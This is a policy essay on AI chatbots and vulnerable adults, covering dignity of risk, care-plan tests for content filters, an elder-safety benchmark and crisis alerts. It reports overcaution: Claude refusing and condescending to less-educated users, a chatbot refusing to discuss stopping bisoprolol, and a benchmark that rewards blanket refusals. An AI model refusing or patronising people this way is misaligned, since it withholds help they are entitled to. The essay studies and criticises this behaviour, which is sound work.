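A company can restrict Ruth without anyone reading her chats. Her chatbot might refuse to discuss a subject, give her a vaguer answer than it gives other people, or tell her to ask her son first. Many protections for teenagers work this way. They intrude less on her privacy than a weekly report to her son would, but they can deprive her of information and choices that other adults have.

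### The right to take ordinary risks

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate and former chaplain at an institution in Kansas, published an article called *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, a title that uses the language of its time. He had visited Denmark and Sweden, where adults with intellectual disabilities travelled around town, worked in industry and had romantic relationships. American institutions prevented most of this in the name of safety. Perske thought people need ordinary risks in order to grow, and wrote of a "dehumanizing indignity in safety".

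In his view, a protection does some harm even when it works. Other adults are allowed to take a late bus, date someone unsuitable or waste some money. A woman who is not allowed to do these things because of her disability has a lower standing than they do. The argument covers only risks that other people ordinarily take, so someone who accepts it can still stop a confused man from walking onto a motorway.

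The idea later entered regulation. Australia's 2019 aged-care standards required providers to support people in taking risks so that they could live the best life they can. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Emily Shea Tanis and Clayton Lewis, who applied the idea to AI in 2020. Tanis and Lewis argued that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks, and that nobody should shield them from risk as a category.

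Dignity of risk is a weak defence of risks that a person doesn't know about. The chatbot had told Wongbandue it was a woman, so he didn't choose to make a night journey to meet software. A rule against that lie would not have restricted his choices. The phrase is also easy to misuse. An understaffed care home could describe a resident's fall as her own choice, and a chatbot company could describe careless design as respect for its users.

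Disability advocates make a related complaint about products that treat adults as children. Suppose Colin, who is 45, asks a chatbot about rent arrears and it responds in a tutoring mode that praises him for asking a good question. He needs short sentences but not praise. Easy Read, a format that British public bodies use for people with learning disabilities, uses short sentences and pictures to explain subjects such as voting, cancer screening and sex, some of which a children's edition would leave out. A chatbot could likewise simplify its wording for Colin without restricting what he may ask about.

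Tone can also have practical effects. "Elderspeak" is the slow, sing-song speech, full of pet names, that some people use with older adults. In a 2009 study, Kristine Williams and colleagues analyzed video recordings of staff caring for 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident would resist care was 55% when staff used elderspeak and 26% when they talked normally. Some staff may have switched to elderspeak because a resident was already upset, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Still, many of these residents seem to have noticed how people were talking to them despite their dementia.

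### Justifying a filter for one person

American regulators have written a procedure that could help decide when a restriction on one adult is fair. Medicaid pays for many disabled people to live in small group homes instead of institutions. A federal rule published in January 2014 gives residents of provider-run homes the right to a lockable door, control over their own schedule, and food and visitors at any time. A provider may limit one of these rights only if the resident's written care plan justifies the limit and covers eight required points.

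The rule doesn't mention chatbots, but its eight points work well as a test for restrictions on their use. Suppose the young woman with Down syndrome who once mistook a violent role play for a real threat is now 22 and lives in such a home. The staff want to lock ChatGPT's content filter on.

| What the plan must contain | What it might say about her |
|---|---|
| A specific need, assessed for this person | She took a violent story for a real threat and was frightened; her diagnosis alone is not enough |
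| Positive support that staff have already given | They practised with her how to tell a story from a real message |
| Milder methods that staff tried and that failed | The chatbot labelled each story as made up, and she still called for help |
| A restriction in proportion to the need | Block violent role play and nothing else |
| Regular data on whether it works | The number of frightening episodes each month, which staff can count without reading her chats |
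| A time limit for review | Three months |
| Informed consent | She agrees after trying the chatbot with and without the filter |
| An assurance that it will do no harm | She can still ask about violence that she has seen or fears |

The existing filter would be disproportionate, because it also covers subjects such as gore and extreme dieting, which have never troubled her. OpenAI could fix this by giving each subject its own switch. A search for milder methods might also show that she needs only a plain label on each story.

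If she refuses, the staff can't lock the filter unless someone with legal authority over the decision consents for her. A filter that a company applied to every adult it considered vulnerable would fail on the first point, because nobody would have assessed whether any of them needed it.

The rule generally bars the provider from writing the care plan, which removes one conflict of interest, but the provider's staff will still supply much of the evidence. The procedure also takes hours of work for each person, so a company with a billion users couldn't carry it out at scale. This is a good reason to offer most controls as options adults can switch on and off themselves.

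Australia's definition is broader. Under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, a restrictive practice is anything that has the effect of restricting a disabled person's rights or freedom of movement. Rules from 2018 regulate five kinds: seclusion, and chemical, mechanical, physical and environmental restraint. Environmental restraint includes limiting someone's free access to "items or activities", so a support worker who locked away Colin's phone or blocked his chatbot could well be using it.

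The worker's employer would need a behaviour support plan from a qualified practitioner and whatever authorisation the state or territory requires. The plan must treat the restriction as a last resort and keep it as short and mild as possible. The employer must also report regularly to a national regulator on how it uses the restriction.

Medicaid's rule protects consent more strongly, because Australian authorities can approve a restriction that the person opposes. Australia has more outside supervision, but providers there still reported over a million uses of restrictive practices without proper authorisation in the year to June 2021. One person's daily medicine can account for hundreds of those uses, but the total is still a poor result for a system meant to use restrictions only as a last resort.

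Neither set of rules governs what a family does at home or what a company does to all its users, so neither would have covered the child-protection software on Elliott Appel's father's phone. A chatbot company could still adopt Australia's reporting duty and publish how many adult accounts have limits the user can't remove, and how many of those limits have lasted more than a year.

### A safety test built on age

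The GrandGuard benchmark comes from the opposite worry, that chatbots protect older people too little. Fan and colleagues derived 50 types of risk involving mental well-being, money, medicine, abuse and privacy from 25 reports of harm involving AI, 1,000 posts from an online forum about elder care and six earlier studies. The benchmark has 10,404 labelled items, with 6,498 prompts and 3,906 chatbot replies, split equally between safe and unsafe. The researchers wrote 500 prompts by hand and generated many more with a language model.

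The meaning of the ten models' scores depends on which prompts count as unsafe, and Fan and colleagues deliberately set a sensitive rule. They count a prompt as unsafe if the user is identifiable as an older adult, the request matches one of the 50 risks and the user mentions no precaution, even if the user has no bad intent. In the version they wrote for an automatic filter, a user counts as older if they are 65 or refer to retirement because of age.

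The example of repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark shows where this rule works and where it doesn't. Suppose three men ask for help: a 34-year-old, a retired electrician who says he is 68, and an 81-year-old who adds that he has dizzy spells. The rule flags the second and third men. But all three need to hear that they should switch off the power and use a torch and a steady stepladder, because working on a light fitting in the dark is a bad idea at any age.

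Suppose the chatbot tells each of the older men that at his age he should stay off ladders and ask his family for help. This advice may prevent a broken hip for the man with dizzy spells, but it is ageist toward the electrician because the chatbot has inferred frailty from his age alone. It should have based the warning on the dizziness.

Fan and colleagues partly anticipate this. Their filter policy classes "You are too old. Don't walk outside. You might fall." as manipulative, and it allows a chatbot to help a healthy older person train for a marathon. But their definition of a safe reply requires it to acknowledge an age-related vulnerability, which pushes models toward mentioning age. The scoring instructions for the two models that did the initial judging require only that the reply name the relevant danger. Good advice about ladders that left out age could therefore pass the initial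 judging without meeting the definition.

The bigger gap is that the ten models were tested only on prompts labelled unsafe. A chatbot that answered every older person with a warning and a refusal would have scored 100%, so the scores don't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. The researchers did write a harmless version of each unsafe prompt, but they used these to train and test filters, not to measure how often chatbots patronise people.

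When Fan and colleagues trained a filter without the harmless versions, it wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten harmless prompts, according to a calculation from their published figures. A filter trained with them wrongly flagged about 4%. A safety team that collects only harmful examples about older users is likely to build a product that treats their harmless messages as dangerous.

The researchers also report what they call a knowledge–action gap. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, it labelled 95.2% unsafe, yet it gave safe replies to only 45%. They treat this gap as the model's failure to act on its own classifications. In some cases it must be, such as when someone describes an obvious fraud and the chatbot explains how to send the money. But a good neighbour might consider a roof repair risky and still explain how to do it, so part of the gap could be an appropriate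 willingness to help.

Fan and colleagues tried to close the gap with a program that screens each message and adds hidden safety instructions before the chatbot answers. It raised DeepSeek V3.2's share of safe replies from 39.6% to 91.8%. The instructions tell the chatbot that the prompt is unsafe and to explain why it can't comply. This approach suits a request to wire money to a stranger much better than the case of the electrician.

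Parts of the filter policy restrict adults much as a teen account restricts minors. The policy classes as unsafe any request from an older adult for explicit sexual content or for a chatbot to play a romantic partner. A healthy couple aged 70 would face a limit much like Hannah's at 15. For anyone described as having cognitive decline, an override also classes as unsafe any request that involves a medical, financial or legal decision, unless it only seeks information. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease may be able to decide to close an unused bank account, and the law would assess her capacity for that decision separately, but the filter would treat it the same way as a decision to sell her house.

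Sixty online participants mostly agreed with the benchmark's labels, with a kappa of 0.78 for prompts and 0.81 for replies. They were following instructions to mark a request unsafe if it could be risky for an older adult even though it was fine for a younger one. Their agreement shows that people can apply this rule, but it doesn't show that older people would want a chatbot to follow it. Fan and colleagues suggest that future work ask older adults to rate how severe the risks are.

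### What a description of the user does to an answer

Hidden instructions like these tell the model something about the user before it answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment on how such descriptions affect a model's answers, although it looked at education, English ability and country of origin instead of age or disability. The researchers put a short biography of an invented or anonymised user in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on school science and common misconceptions. They then compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 with those the models gave without a biography.

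On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for users who weren't native English speakers. Accuracy dropped most for users in both groups. The effects were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they weren't statistically significant.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated users who weren't native speakers, against 3.6% when given no biography. The other two models' refusal rates hardly changed. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. In one case, Claude told a user that the question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, though it had correctly answered questions like this for other people.

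Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training may have taught the model to avoid answering people it might mislead. If so, the condescension began as caution. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their schooling. The models are also very old by now, although MIT News' *Study* reports that the work reached an AI conference in Singapore only in 2026. Newer models may behave much better. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot is told that someone has dementia.

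A company that plans to store "cognitive impairment" in a user's profile can easily test whether those words change its model's answers. It can ask the same thousand questions with and without them, and compare the accuracy, refusals and tone. It should do this before the feature goes live, because Ruth won't be able to see the answers other people get. The test is more urgent if the chatbot remembers users across conversations, since one remark about a diagnosis could affect everything it tells her afterwards.

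### Five protections in daily use

Meng and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over who already used AI products with protections for cognitive impairment. Of these, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. They interviewed 31 of the people directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. For the other 14, they interviewed a doctor or a relative. The products included medical question-and-answer assistants, memory training, health apps and companion chatbots.

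The researchers identified five ways in which these products protected people. All five had supporters, and all five could go wrong:

| Protection | An example | Who found it useful | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on answers | An assistant gave only general possibilities for a man's dizziness and suggested a doctor | The man trusted it more because it didn't pretend to know | Another man wanted a general idea and kept hearing that he should see a doctor |
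| Approval by another person | A man of 60 couldn't change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan | A doctor liked having someone accountable | A man of 67 objected that he was an adult and could decide some things himself |
| Step-by-step prompts | An app asked a man about a drawer he might have opened, and he slowly remembered where his medicine was | A woman's doctor wanted her to keep using her mind | The man of 60 grew tired and wanted to stop using the app |
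| Limits on companionship | A chatbot ended a long chat and suggested doing something else | A doctor feared that AI would weaken fragile relationships | Some people found the chatbot easier to talk to than other people |
| Warnings and shared settings | An app announced that it was recording | A doctor thought vulnerable people needed help with privacy | A man didn't understand the notice and felt uneasy |

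Nearly everyone with mild impairment said these protections conflicted in some way with their independence. They could still tell when a restriction went further than they needed. The man of 60 wanted to chat with AI like anyone else and not be "treated like someone who is about to die". A woman of 66 said, "These accessibility designs themselves are big barriers." She faced several protections at once, including extra steps, other people's approval, and limits on her chatting time and on the information she received, though she could have done some of the tasks alone.

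The face scan was an excessive response to a sensible worry. If the reminder was for medicine, a mistaken change could matter. But the app could have let him change the time and shown the old one beside it for a few days, with a button to restore it. He would have kept control of his reminder, and a visiting relative could have spotted an error.

The same protections often suited people with severe impairment better. Extra approval adds little burden when someone else is already helping with every step. Many used AI only now and then, to check a reminder or find out what to do next. A relative pressed the buttons, and a doctor or family member checked any suggestion before the person acted on it. One family caregiver said the product only needed to tell the man in his care the next step.

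All the evidence about severe impairment comes from caregivers, who in five of the eleven cases were doctors who saw the patients mostly in clinics. Meng and colleagues used these accounts only to describe what people did, not what they felt. The study also didn't measure how many accidents, frauds or medical mistakes the protections prevented, so it can't show that the restrictions did more good than harm at any level of impairment.

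People with severe impairment made few of these complaints, but that does not necessarily mean they approved of the restrictions. One caregiver said of a woman with severe impairment that she "just does whatever she's told". She may be content, she may dislike the restrictions but be unable to explain why, or she may have stopped expecting anyone to listen. The British guidance on care homes also warns staff that compliance does not mean consent.

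Other explanations are less troubling. People who use a product once a week have fewer chances to become annoyed with it, and the caregiver may now be the one who struggles with the extra steps. Some people also come to prefer simpler help. A man of 69 with moderate impairment said that limited information would have made him angry before his illness but was now just right. His own comparison of the two periods is good evidence of acceptance, and the woman who does as she is told has given no comparable evidence.

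A company that judged its protections by caregivers' satisfaction would therefore learn too little. The more effectively a restriction keeps people out of decisions, the fewer of them are able to complain about it. Meng and colleagues recommend measuring whether people start conversations themselves, understand the answers and challenge suggestions. They also recommend listening to people with mild impairment while they can still describe what bothers them.

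The other main proposal is harder to support. It would have products adjust protection from moment to moment, using signs such as slow replies or frustration, and relax oversight when a user consistently shows sound judgement. A product could reasonably offer a shorter answer to someone who seems tired, but these signs are too unreliable to justify taking a choice away. Slow typing can come from arthritis, and the product itself can cause frustration. The law also presumes that adults can decide for themselves, so they shouldn't have to pass a series of tests set by a chatbot before it treats them as adults.

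### One request, three answers

Suppose Ruth types that she is 80 and wants to stop taking her bisoprolol because it makes her dizzy. Bisoprolol is a common medicine for high blood pressure and heart disease. Dizziness is a known side effect and can cause falls, so her complaint is serious, and her doctor might agree that she needs a lower dose or another drug. But stopping suddenly can cause a racing heart or chest pain and, in some people with heart disease, a heart attack.

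The chatbot could refuse, replying that it can't advise on prescribed medicines and that Ruth should speak to her doctor. This leaves out the fact she most needs, which is that she shouldn't stop taking the medicine all at once. If her next appointment is three weeks away, she may well stop tonight. A bank that holds a payment keeps the money where it is, but refusing to discuss a tablet has no effect on whether Ruth takes it. The refusal would even fail GrandGuard's test, because it avoids enabling harm but doesn't mention any danger.

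A plain answer would explain that bisoprolol can cause dizziness, especially when she stands up, and that doctors usually reduce it gradually because stopping suddenly can affect the heart. It would advise her to talk to a pharmacist or doctor, today if she can, and to keep taking it until then. It would add that fainting or chest pain needs urgent help. A man of 45 with the same complaint should get nearly the same answer.

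Under Fan and colleagues' policy, Ruth's phrasing could determine whether she gets this answer. If the filter has information about her dementia, "Help me stop my tablets" counts as unsafe because it involves a medical decision. "What happens if people stop these tablets suddenly?" should pass because it is only a request for information. She needs the same facts in both cases, and a person with dementia is less likely to find the acceptable wording.

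The third possibility draws on supported decision-making, in which a helper explains and the person decides. The chatbot would first ask whether she wants to get rid of the tablets or the dizziness, since changing the dose might be enough to deal with the dizziness. It would then give her one fact at a time, starting with the danger of stopping suddenly in case she leaves early. It could invite her to put the choice in her own words. Fan and colleagues advise against quizzing people about their memory, which is useful here because a question that feels like an exam may end the conversation.

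Next it would set out her options, such as calling the pharmacist this afternoon or asking the doctor for a review. It could write down the question for her to read out on the phone, and offer to include her son if she would like him there. If she still says she will stop, it should tell her clearly that it advises against this and why. It shouldn't pretend to agree, and it shouldn't invent a more frightening risk to make her comply.

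This help depends on knowing what Ruth takes. *AI-Care* (Yadav, 2026) describes an assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease that bases its answers about medicines and allergies on records that caregivers have checked, instead of letting the language model compose them freely. Four people with mild to moderate impairment tried it, completed the tasks and found it trustworthy. A trial with four people can show that such a product is usable, but not that it is safe, and users may trust an assistant that is wrong.

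A checked record of someone's prescriptions is better than a guess, but it shows only what the doctor prescribed. Ruth may have since stopped taking the tablets. If she says so, the assistant should keep her statement alongside the record instead of using the record to correct her, because the pharmacist will need both.

Supported decisions take longer, and the man of 60 in Meng and colleagues' study would probably find this one exhausting. The chatbot can avoid that by giving everyone the plain answer first, then asking whether they want to go through it step by step. Ruth can accept and a retired pharmacist can decline without the company having to work out which of them has dementia. If Ruth can't follow the slower version either, someone with legal authority may have to decide about the tablets for her. The chatbot can't determine that she lacks the capacity to decide, but it can leave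 the warning about stopping the tablets suddenly on her screen, with the pharmacist's number underneath.

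## Alerting another person

Ruth's chatbot could also alert someone else when she is in trouble. An alert reveals far less than a chat log, because her son learns nothing for months and then gets a message about a single event. Whether this protects her depends on who receives the alert, what triggers it and what the recipient does next.

### ChatGPT's two alert systems

ChatGPT has one alert system for the parents of teenagers and another, Trusted Contact, for adults. The table compares them as OpenAI describes them on its current help page for parental controls and in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

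| | Parental safety notifications | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipient | Parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts; one parent per teenager | The user names one adult, who must accept within a week |
| What triggers an alert | A serious self-harm concern; signs of disordered eating; permanent closure of the account over violence. OpenAI is adding alerts for chats it ends and accounts it suspends over violence | Talk of suicide that signals a serious safety concern |
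| Who reviews it | Trained staff for self-harm and eating; possibly a different process for violence | Software flags the chat, then trained staff review it |
| What ChatGPT tells the user first | The help page describes no warning | That it may notify the contact |
| What the message contains | The type of concern, any action against the account, and sources of help; no chat | That suicide came up in a worrying way, and advice on checking in; no chat |
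| Who can end the link | Either person; OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it | Either person |

Only the adult system is described as warning the user. When software flags an adult's conversation, ChatGPT encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to begin, according to OpenAI's launch post. The conversation can go to reviewers, and the contact can be alerted, only if the user has been warned. The warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact before an alert from OpenAI frightens them. It also gives someone determined to die a reason to stop typing, a drawback that OpenAI apparently accepts for adults.

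OpenAI broadened the teen triggers during 2026. According to *Przedstawiamy kontrolę rodzicielską*, the Polish version of its launch page, the company added alerts about violence bans in July and doesn't intend them to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. It announced the eating-disorder alerts in August.

The adult trigger is still narrow, and its wording has narrowed further. The launch post in May referred to users who may have discussed "harming themselves", whereas the current help page mentions only suicide. OpenAI may mean the same thing by both, but a woman who cuts herself without wanting to die can't tell whether OpenAI would alert her contact.

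Suppose the mother of a 17-year-old with anorexia receives the eating-disorder alerts. These stop when ChatGPT starts treating the daughter as an adult, and the daughter can't restore them through Trusted Contact even if she wants to. Adults' freedom to diet as they like is a good reason not to alert anyone without their consent, but here the daughter would be consenting. OpenAI could let adults choose which concerns trigger an alert, such as eating, mania or large payments to strangers, so that it wouldn't have to decide which adults are vulnerable. Each extra trigger would mean more false alarms and more private chats read by staff, so it would make sense to add triggers one at a time and count the errors.

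### How many people the alerts could concern

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that these groups were 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. Some people were in both groups.

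These figures are based on signs of a problem in people's messages, not on diagnoses, and they may be higher now that ChatGPT has more users. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare cases, and a dementia detector would face the same difficulty.

Neither alert system covers psychosis or mania on its own. A man who empties his bank account because he thinks he has been chosen to save the world triggers no alert unless he also talks about suicide. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because a manic business plan can closely resemble an enthusiastic one, and a mistaken alert would make a family think a healthy relative is ill. But people with psychosis or mania are the users most likely to lose the ability to make decisions for a few weeks, and they can't request alerts for these conditions even when they are well.

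Human review limits how far OpenAI could expand the alerts. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. If only one user in twenty had named a contact, about 125 reviewers would be enough. OpenAI describes its team as small and aims to complete each review in under an hour. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the child-safety advocate Josh Golin asks how many chats the company reviews each day, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each chat. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of these figures.

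### Whether the alerts arrive

When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested the parental alerts, none of the parent accounts received one. Its testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played children in crisis for between a few minutes and an hour. One persona was a 13-year-old asking how to cut herself more deeply. Another was a 17-year-old who was restricting her food and had felt faint after sports practice.

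Four alerts did arrive during tests that ran for weeks. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, and psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 called for a crisis resource. The parent account got two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, 251 of 450 prompts on another account called for a crisis resource, and two alerts arrived, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither included the time of the conversation, and no more arrived although the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

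OpenAI said the testing did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work, because alerts can take hours to activate after two accounts are linked. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive topics rather than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but the accounts that produced no alerts had also been linked for less time and were free, while those that produced alerts were paid. Whatever the reason, a parent can't count on hearing about a crisis that begins and ends in one evening. The institute reports that some mental-health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar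 disclosure.

Engadget reports that a Common Sense test in November 2025 found delays of 24 hours or more. Response times may be improving, but it is hard to be sure with so few alerts to compare.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Trusted Contact. Like the teen alerts, it relies on software to flag conversations and staff to review them, so it could miss a crisis in the same way. The teen results don't show how often it does. A missed alert can itself do harm if the contact hears nothing and assumes that all is well. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone.

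NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that Trusted Contact also doesn't work in ChatGPT's voice mode, although OpenAI says it is working on this. Colin, who finds long messages hard to read, may well prefer to talk. He could name his sister as his contact, tell ChatGPT aloud that he wants to die, and wrongly assume that she will hear about it.

### Trusted contacts at a brokerage

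Since 2018, American brokers have used a contact system built for adults. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), announced two rules in *Regulatory Notice 17-11* (2017). Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account. Rule 2165 lets firms temporarily hold money when they suspect someone is exploiting a customer.

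Suppose Ruth tells her broker to sell $40,000 of shares and send the money to a man she met online. The broker would go through these steps:

1. It checks whether she is a "specified adult". Under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, this means anyone aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes has an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests.
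2. It decides whether it reasonably believes that somebody has exploited her, is doing so, or is trying or about to. Her age is not enough.
3. If so, it may hold the sale or the payment. The rule FINRA wrote permits a hold but doesn't require one.
4. Within two business days, it tells Ruth, anyone else authorised to use the account, and her trusted contact. It can leave out a person it suspects of taking part in the exploitation, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA's Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*.

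The contact has no authority over the account. If Ruth named her son, he can't cancel the sale, but he can tell the broker that nobody in the family has heard of this man, or that a court has appointed a guardian. OpenAI, by contrast, asks ChatGPT's contact to check on the user and doesn't ask for information in return.

Holding a payment matters even more than phoning Ruth's son, because the hold works even if he can't answer. ChatGPT can't delay a suicidal crisis, but a chatbot that makes payments could delay a suspicious payment and give Ruth and her son time to look at it.

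FINRA's age line is as crude as any other, but the rule also requires suspicion of exploitation, so most customers over 65 will never notice it. An AI company that insists on using age should add the same requirement.

The length of a hold is harder to defend. A hold can now last up to 55 business days (11 weeks). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed extending the maximum to 145 business days (29 weeks), and in August FINRA said it would soon publish the change for formal comment. A fraud investigation can easily take months, but a hold of half a year could stop Ruth from paying for a new roof, and by then a court or public agency should be making the decision.

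Some evidence suggests that enlisting financial firms helps. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) found that suspected cases of elder abuse fell after American states passed laws giving financial professionals a role in stopping it. Such laws can combine reporting, delays and legal protection for firms that act, so the fall can't be credited to trusted contacts alone. The number of suspected cases also depends on who is looking for them. Even so, the evidence for alerts from a chatbot is weaker.

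### When the contact is the danger

One of the institute's test personas was a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father. The tester told ChatGPT that if it contacted him, he would "def kill me". No alert arrived in that test, but a system that worked as advertised might have sent one to a parent like him. She also couldn't have unlinked her account from his without his knowing.

Adults can choose someone safer, but only if no one else makes the choice for them. A controlling husband could take his wife's phone, enter his own email address and accept the invitation. He would then learn whenever ChatGPT's reviewers thought she might be suicidal, and could use that information against her in a dispute over their children.

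Older people can also lose more money to relatives and friends than to strangers. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined reports of suspected elder exploitation filed by financial institutions. The average loss was about $50,000 when the older person knew the suspect and about $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. The figures don't show how often the suspect is a named contact, and nobody seems to have measured that.

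FINRA's exception for suspected contacts would be easy to copy. OpenAI's reviewers may read the flagged conversation, so if a woman has just written that her husband hits her, they can decide not to alert him. Such an accusation may be false, for instance if she is psychotic and believes he is poisoning her food. Withholding the alert would then deprive her of help from someone who loves her, but sending it to a real abuser could get her hurt. OpenAI currently allows users only one contact, and letting them name a second could reduce both risks.

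### When the user names nobody

Most investors haven't named a trusted contact, even though brokers have to ask for one. AltsWire's *FINRA Proposes Changes to Combat Fraud and Protect Senior Investors* (2026) reports that 42% of investors in a 2024 survey had named one. A legal summary on JD Supra explains that a customer can decline and that asking is ordinarily enough to satisfy the rule. Long and Mierswa (2026) suggest in a comment to FINRA that "trusted" reminds people of "trustee" and makes them fear losing control of their money. FINRA proposes to let firms say "emergency contact" instead.

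OpenAI doesn't reliably ask users to set up Trusted Contact. An NPR producer who opened a new ChatGPT account saw no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked ChatGPT about it, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company also said the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

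Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside held focus groups with members of her organisation's peer support groups, who have struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They liked the idea of naming someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to see themselves as a burden, so they may be especially reluctant to add a name.

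OpenAI should ask users during setup whether they want to name a contact, with a plain option to say no. Requiring a name, as China does, would push some people into choosing someone they are afraid of. Others have nobody to name. A support worker or a neighbour might agree to be the contact, but some of the loneliest users will still have no one, and they depend entirely on the chatbot's replies. In the institute's tests of teen accounts, ChatGPT failed to give a crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. Fixing that would help every user, including those who never open the settings.

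### When the user removes the contact

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder names her sister as her contact in March, when she is well. In June she becomes manic, decides that her sister is jealous of her, and removes her, which OpenAI lets users do at any time. If the mania turns into a suicidal depression in July, ChatGPT will not alert her sister.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* says that a contact who is removed may receive a notice, and that there can be different reasons for the removal. A user's sister may recognise the removal as a sign of mania and call. But the same notice would go to a husband who had named himself as his wife's contact, and he might punish her for removing him that evening.

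When someone taps the button to remove a contact, OpenAI can't tell which of these two women she is. The wife needs the removal to be silent, while the woman with bipolar disorder might prefer that her contact be notified. The company could let each user choose when she adds the contact and confirm the choice later, when she is signed in alone. Silence is the safer default, because a sister has other ways of noticing that something is wrong. Making removal slow or impossible would be a much bigger step than notifying the contact, since the woman would be restricting her own future choices.

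### When the alert brings the police

OpenAI advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, listen, and help the person find more support. It tells them to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan to harm themselves or can't stay safe. This advice is sensible, but the alert gives the contact little information for judging the danger. It doesn't include what the user wrote, and OpenAI's sample message doesn't give the time of the conversation. A brother 300 miles away who phones twice and gets no answer may call the police because he can't think of anything else to do, even though the user may only be asleep.

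OpenAI can involve the authorities more directly under its teen system. When the company launched parental controls in 2025, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* that a warning could go to emergency services if necessary.

Nobody appears to have published data on what happens after either kind of ChatGPT alert. The nearest figures come from American schools that scan pupils' accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that nearly 500 alerts over about four years in Polk County, Florida, had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed urgent hospital care, and results will differ between adults contacted by a relative and pupils in a building with police officers. But the figures show that an alert meant to start a conversation can lead to someone being hospitalised against their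 will.

Involuntary treatment can save a life, but it can also do harm. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) estimates the effects of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by comparing doctors who hospitalise people more readily with those who do so less readily. Among patients whom one doctor would hospitalise and another would send home, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The finding doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit. A vague alert that sends police to someone's door will probably produce many cases on which doctors would disagree.

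Adding the time of the conversation would help the contact without revealing what the user said. When users set up Trusted Contact, OpenAI could also ask what they would want to happen first. A woman might write that her neighbour has a key, her local crisis team knows her, and a police car outside would make everything worse. The alert could include her note verbatim above the number for emergency services.

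## When capacity changes over time

A better on/off switch would not have solved the problem of the woman with bipolar disorder who named her sister as her contact in March and removed her in June. Suppose the woman, Nadia, is 34 and has had two six-week manic episodes in the past five years. A permanent spending limit would have covered those 12 weeks, but it would also have restricted her for about 248 weeks when she needed no help. With no limit, she would have been unprotected during both episodes. Nadia could turn the limit on herself when an episode begins, but she feels better than ever at that point and might see no reason to.

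A switch doesn't suit Ruth any better, although her dementia has no well periods of that kind. Her son would have to pick a day to turn everything on. If he did it at her diagnosis, she would lose choices she could have kept making for years. If he waited until she plainly couldn't manage, she might already have lost the money. A switch also couldn't adjust to changes within a day, and Ruth is clearer at ten in the morning than at six in the evening.

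### One decision or a thousand small ones

English judges have also struggled with changing capacity, because the capacity test applies to the moment of decision. *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (Newton, 2019) concerned a 64-year-old woman with a personality disorder and badly controlled diabetes. She could sometimes weigh up advice about insulin or food, but at other times her emotions overwhelmed her. In October 2018 an ambulance crew left her at her care home because they judged that she had capacity to refuse hospital. By the next day she was barely responsive, and her blood sugar was too high to record.

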